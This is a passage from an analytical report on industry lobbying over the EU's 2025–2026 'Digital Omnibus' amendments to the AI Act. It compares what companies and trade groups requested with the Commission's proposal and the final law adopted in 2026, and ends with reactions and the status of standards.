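European manufacturers did not get their main structural request either. DIGITALEUROPE and Bitkom wanted the Act to reach all Annex I products, including medical devices and machinery, only through sectoral laws, as it does cars and aircraft. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would still apply directly to these products, but later. Both associations had also asked the Commission to replace the Act's fundamental rights impact assessments with the assessments that data protection law already requires. Together with the European AI Forum, they wanted any system that successfully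 left a regulatory sandbox to gain a presumption of conformity. The Commission proposed neither change. It also counted common specifications among the support measures, though DIGITALEUROPE had wanted to abolish them, fearing they would discourage companies from working on the standards.

### Whether lobbying caused the match

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl believe the proposal reflected what companies had requested. In their January 2026 analysis, they compared the proposed changes to EU privacy law and the AI Act with passages from lobby papers. On the AI Act, they found matches for registration, the delay and sensitive data. They concluded that a year-long campaign by large technology companies and the Trump administration "has clearly paid off".

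The groups' quotations show that companies had asked for these changes in advance. But because the groups started from the Commission's proposal, their analysis could not include requests the Commission had refused. DIGITALEUROPE's paper contains about 15 recommendations, of which the analysis quotes two in its AI Act chapter. Some of the matches are also looser than the groups suggest. They call the registration change "completely in line" with DIGITALEUROPE's position, although the association wanted to abolish the entire database. They cite Meta on the delay without noting that the Commission had rejected most of what Meta wanted the pause for. They also present the changes as the wishes of Big Tech, but the European AI Forum had asked for all three, including at least the looser test for sensitive data, on behalf of start-ups and smaller firms.

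The similarity may also have a common cause, since the Commission and the companies were both responding to late standards, and making the rules wait for the standards is an obvious remedy. Shared wording would be better evidence of influence. Bitkom's autumn paper repeats whole passages of DIGITALEUROPE's June paper almost word for word, so one almost certainly drew on the other. The AI Act amendments show no such borrowing from either group. The repetition between the two papers also means that the number of associations asking for a delay overstates how many reached that view independently.

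According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the digital industry's annual spending on lobbying rose by about a third in two years, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. The figures cover lobbying on all digital subjects, and the two organisations do not estimate how much was spent on the AI Act.

Governments also wanted a delay, sometimes before the companies did. Johannes Schildt, the Swedish founder who drafted the start-up letter, began writing it only after Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a freeze. The chief executives "welcomed" discussions of a postponement that were already under way. Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* describes backing for the idea among ministers and from the Commission's technology chief. But companies lobbied governments too, so governments are not an independent check on industry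 influence. DOT Europe wrote to the Danish government about sensitive data, and the papers by Bitkom, Meta and Google are in the German parliament's lobby register.

Corporate Europe Observatory published a separate article in November 2025 on the Commission's meetings with industry while it was preparing the package. The January analysis refers to that article but does not connect any particular meeting with a change to the AI Act. The only meetings it counts are 38 between Meta and far-right members of the European Parliament, and the Parliament did not write the proposal.

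The United States also put pressure on the EU. Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive" EU regulation in February 2025, and the Financial Times later reported contacts between the EU and the Trump administration over changes to the Act. But if Washington had dictated the terms, the proposal would probably have included some relief for general-purpose models, whose leading developers are mostly American. The published proposal also gave existing generative systems less extra time than the earlier draft had.

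The evidence that companies influenced the proposal is stronger for the permanent changes than for the delay. Late standards are enough reason to postpone the high-risk rules, whoever asked for it, but not to end registration or drop the literacy duty. The Commission had little evidence beyond the companies' own account that either requirement was a heavy burden. Companies gave that account partly in open consultations, so they could have influenced the proposal without private meetings.

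## What changed before the delay became law

After the Commission published its proposal, companies asked for further concessions, but on several points the final law gave them less than the Commission had proposed. The European Parliament and the Council set the high-risk rules to start on the latest dates the Commission had allowed for, but restored duties the Commission had wanted to drop. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, six days before the Annex III rules would otherwise have applied.

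### New requests after the proposal

Meta dismissed the Commission's text as "limited adjustments" in its *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), which Estonia's justice ministry registered on 18 December. Meta wanted all the high-risk rules to start on 2 August 2028, because it thought staggered dates would create legal uncertainty. It wanted the pause to cover general-purpose AI models too, including the fines for their providers. It asked for time until February 2028 for the transparency duties in Article 50, which cover chatbots, deepfakes and the marking of synthetic content. Meta also wanted regulators to have a legal duty to promote innovation. It opposed lighter penalties for small mid-caps, arguing that risk depends on the system, not the developer's size.

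On 8 January 2026 the same ministry registered a paper headed *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026). The register gives the sender only as "A. B.", so its author is unknown. The paper objected to restrictions on "gatekeepers", the largest platforms under EU competition rules, which suggests that it came from a big platform company or an association that represents some. It called on the legislators to fix the start dates at December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems, arguing that a date that depended on a Commission decision was a "moving target". It also proposed an extra year to mark synthetic content and label deepfakes, for new systems as well as existing ones.

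DIGITALEUROPE was more worried about the procedure. In *AI omnibus* (16 February 2026), it argued that the Commission had tied an urgent delay to amendments that needed proper debate. Parliament and the Council would have to rush the whole package through for the delay to take effect in time, although EU laws took about 20 months on average in the previous parliamentary term. DIGITALEUROPE therefore wanted a separate law for the delay, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the default dates. It also asked for a 12-month grace period for the transparency duties and an end to registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk.

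In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) of 12 March, 48 trade associations, including Bitkom and the European carmakers' and medical technology associations, repeated the request for a separate delay. They had a good precedent in the similar postponement of sustainability reporting rules, which the Commission had proposed in February 2025 and Parliament had approved on 3 April that year. But their main concern was products that already had their own safety laws. They wanted to move all of these products from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already covers cars and aircraft.

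To show the burden, the statement cites a Commission estimate that a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system could face initial costs of up to €319,000. It also cites a figure of €600,000 from the study by Kilian and colleagues. Neither figure shows how much a company would save if the same requirements applied through product law instead.

By this stage, companies had adapted their requests to the proposal. In October Meta had wanted a pause with no end date, and in June 2025 DIGITALEUROPE had wanted the rules to wait for the standards, however late they came. Both now asked for dates that the Commission had already proposed as backstops. A match between these later requests and the final law is weak evidence of influence, because the requests partly repeated the Commission's own proposal.

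### From a movable date to fixed dates

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March, and negotiations between the two began that day. According to Shadow AI Watch (2026), a website on AI governance, both positions moved the deadline to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It seems neither institution had to persuade the other to give up the availability decision.

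In the final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Recital 40 gives much the same reasons for the delay as the Commission did. The legislators kept two dates because the original Act had two, and because companies needed time to adapt.

The legislators did not explain in the recital why the dates no longer depend on a Commission decision. The most likely reason is legal certainty. The data protection authorities had doubted that a movable deadline would provide it, and the legislators mentioned legal certainty when they called on the Commission to have the support measures ready "in due time". That call appears only in a recital, so the rules will start on the fixed dates even if the Commission fails to act on it.

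Fixing the dates at the backstops could only lengthen the delay, because the Commission can no longer bring the rules forward by deciding early. The exemption for existing systems runs until the same dates, so it may also cover more systems.

Negotiators missed their 28 April target for a deal because they disagreed about Annex I products, according to a briefing on Mondaq. They reached a provisional agreement early on 7 May (European Parliament, 2026). Parliament approved the text on 16 June, replacing its March amendments with the agreed version (European Parliament, 2026). In its statement on the vote, Parliament said the law would help companies comply while keeping the Act's main provisions. The Council approved it on 29 June.

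The process took eight months. Legislators changed the substance of the proposal in that time, though DIGITALEUROPE had feared that the pace would leave no room to do so. Their text amends the AI Act in 43 numbered points, ten more than the proposal, and several reverse what the Commission had wanted.

### Duties that survived

Providers must still register an Annex III system that they judge not to be high-risk. The legislators called registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, and cut only two entries from the form. One is the short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt, so the public can see that a company has claimed an exemption but will learn less about why. Authorities can still request the full assessment.

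The final text also keeps companies' AI literacy duty, which the Commission had wanted to drop, but weakens it. Providers and deployers must "take measures to support" the AI literacy of their staff, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The Commission and the member states must help them, for instance with practical examples. Because companies still have to act, they will not save the full amount the Commission estimated.

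The legislators accepted the Commission's wider scope for using sensitive data, but not its looser test. Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models may now use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is "strictly necessary". Except where providers of high-risk systems are meeting the Act's own requirements, the bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. This is close to what the data protection authorities had recommended. Meta, which had asked the legislators to keep the Commission's wording, got the scope it wanted but with a stricter condition.

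Lawmakers shortened the grace period for marking synthetic content from the six months the Commission had proposed to four. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Newer systems had to comply from 2 August, when the other transparency duties also started. All the industry papers that addressed these duties had asked for at least a year.

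### Small mid-caps and the AI Office

Small mid-caps kept the advantages the Commission had proposed for them. The legislators also let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, which the Act had reserved for the smallest firms.

The final text gives the AI Office the supervisory role that the Commission had proposed and extends it to cases where the system and the underlying model come from different companies in the same corporate group. National authorities continue to supervise AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the courts, as well as certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

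The legislators spelled out the office's powers in far more detail than the Commission had. Its officials can inspect and seal business premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can add a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover. When a national authority asks the office to look into a suspected breach, it must say within four months whether it will act. Meta had suggested giving regulators a duty to promote innovation, but none of these provisions resembles that.

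The AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment that a system under its supervision needs before sale. *EU Digital Omnibus*, a paper whose author is unidentified, warned of a bottleneck and called for providers to be able to choose their own assessor. The legislators did not grant that choice, but they require the Commission to give the work to notified bodies, the independent organisations that already test products under EU law.

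### Machinery and other products

Machinery is the only product group that moved to Section B. The EU's Machinery Regulation will govern machines that use AI, and the Commission must add requirements to it that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the high-risk rules start for other Annex I products. Manufacturers will therefore follow one law instead of two, but the legislators wanted the level of protection to stay the same.

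Medical devices, radio equipment and the other Section A products stayed in that section. This is a little surprising for medical devices, because the Commission itself had proposed moving them out in December 2025, as part of a separate package on health law. DIGITALEUROPE had cited that package as proof that applying the Act directly to regulated products does not work.

Manufacturers of these products got several smaller concessions instead:

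- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where AI Act requirements can give way to product laws that protect people at least equally well.
- AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
- A product that needs outside assessment only because of risks such as radio interference does not become high-risk for that reason.

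The first of these could spare medical device makers much duplicate work or very little, depending on decisions the Commission has yet to make.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

In one of the most visible changes to the Commission's proposal, the legislators added a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

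The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers general image generators whose providers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent such output, if that output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce. Users break the ban only if they set out to create such material. The provision makes the Act stricter and is unrelated to the late standards.

### Which of the later requests succeeded

| Request after November 2025 | Who asked | Result |
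|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028 | *EU Digital Omnibus*, DIGITALEUROPE | Met |
| One date, August 2028, for all high-risk systems | Meta | Refused for Annex III |
| Pause for general-purpose AI models | Meta | Refused |
| A year or more of extra time for transparency duties | Meta, *EU Digital Omnibus*, DIGITALEUROPE | Refused; four months, for marking by existing systems only |
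| Separate law for the delay | DIGITALEUROPE, joint statement | Refused |
| Regulated products under product law | DIGITALEUROPE, joint statement | Partly met: machinery moved |
| No registration of systems judged not high-risk | DIGITALEUROPE | Refused; shorter form |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias in all AI systems | Meta | Partly met: stricter test |
| No lighter penalties for small mid-caps | Meta | Refused |
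| Free choice of outside assessor | *EU Digital Omnibus* | Partly met: notified bodies do the work |

DIGITALEUROPE also wanted the Act's articles, not just a recital, to state that the exemption for existing systems covers every later unit of the same model. The final text still includes this only in a recital, which guides courts but does not bind them as an article does.

### Reactions to the law

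Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased with the extra time. They gained 16 months because they use credit scoring, which is on the Annex III list. From August 2026, they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

Other businesses were less content, though their complaints were about the EU's whole simplification campaign, which also covers fields such as energy and chemicals. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) summarises Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the campaign too slow, too costly and too complicated. The interviews are weak evidence of what businesses thought of the AI Act amendments in particular, which passed quickly by EU standards.

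Civil society groups objected to the law as a whole. *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by AlgorithmWatch and other European organisations, argues that the amendments "should not have happened". It says the Commission should have supported the Act with guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening it before important safeguards applied. The criticism is fair about the Commission's own guidance, but by November 2025 no amount of support could have produced the standards by the following August. The word "rollback" in the analysis's title fits the delay and the exemption for existing systems better than it fits registration or sensitive data, where the legislators undid much of what the Commission had proposed.

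The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticised the law from nearly the opposite direction. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published on Verfassungsblog on 1 September 2026, she argues that the Act demands too much and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". In her view, the real problems lie in the Act's design. It applies a single set of standards to fields as different as health care and policing, too few notified bodies are qualified to assess a product under several laws at once, and it remains unclear how the authorities will work together. She praises the ban on nudification apps as an example of legislators finding a specific problem and fixing it.

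Raposo is right that a later date does not solve most of these problems. Her argument is weaker on missing standards, the one problem that time can solve, provided the standards bodies finish their work. She also does not discuss the move of machinery to product law, which changed the Act's design as manufacturers had wanted. Some of her remedies would themselves have taken time, and a legislature that barely passed a delay before August 2026 could hardly have rewritten the standards system as well.

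### The standards at the end of 2026

The only standard published so far covers AI providers' quality management systems and came out in October 2026, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service. On 21 October all the others were still in development, although the fourth quarter, CEN and CENELEC's target for the delayed ones, had begun. Drawing on a November 2025 report to the standards committee, DIGITALEUROPE had already warned that several would not be ready until late 2026 or 2027.

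The Commission still has to cite each standard after it is published. If companies need a year from citation, as industry maintains, the Commission would have had to cite every standard by 2 December 2026 to give providers of Annex III systems enough time. This was not feasible for most standards. A standard cited in spring 2027 would leave these providers about eight months, which is much better than the original timetable but less than the year that had been a main argument for the delay. Providers of Annex I systems would have a full year with any standard cited by August 2027.

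On 27 November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called for more openness in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Access to the drafts could help companies outside the committee prepare before the standards are published.

There is no clear sign yet that anyone is seeking a further delay. Another delay would require a new amending law, because the legislators gave the Commission no power to move the dates. But if many standards are still missing in the summer of 2027, companies will be able to make the same argument that worked in 2026.
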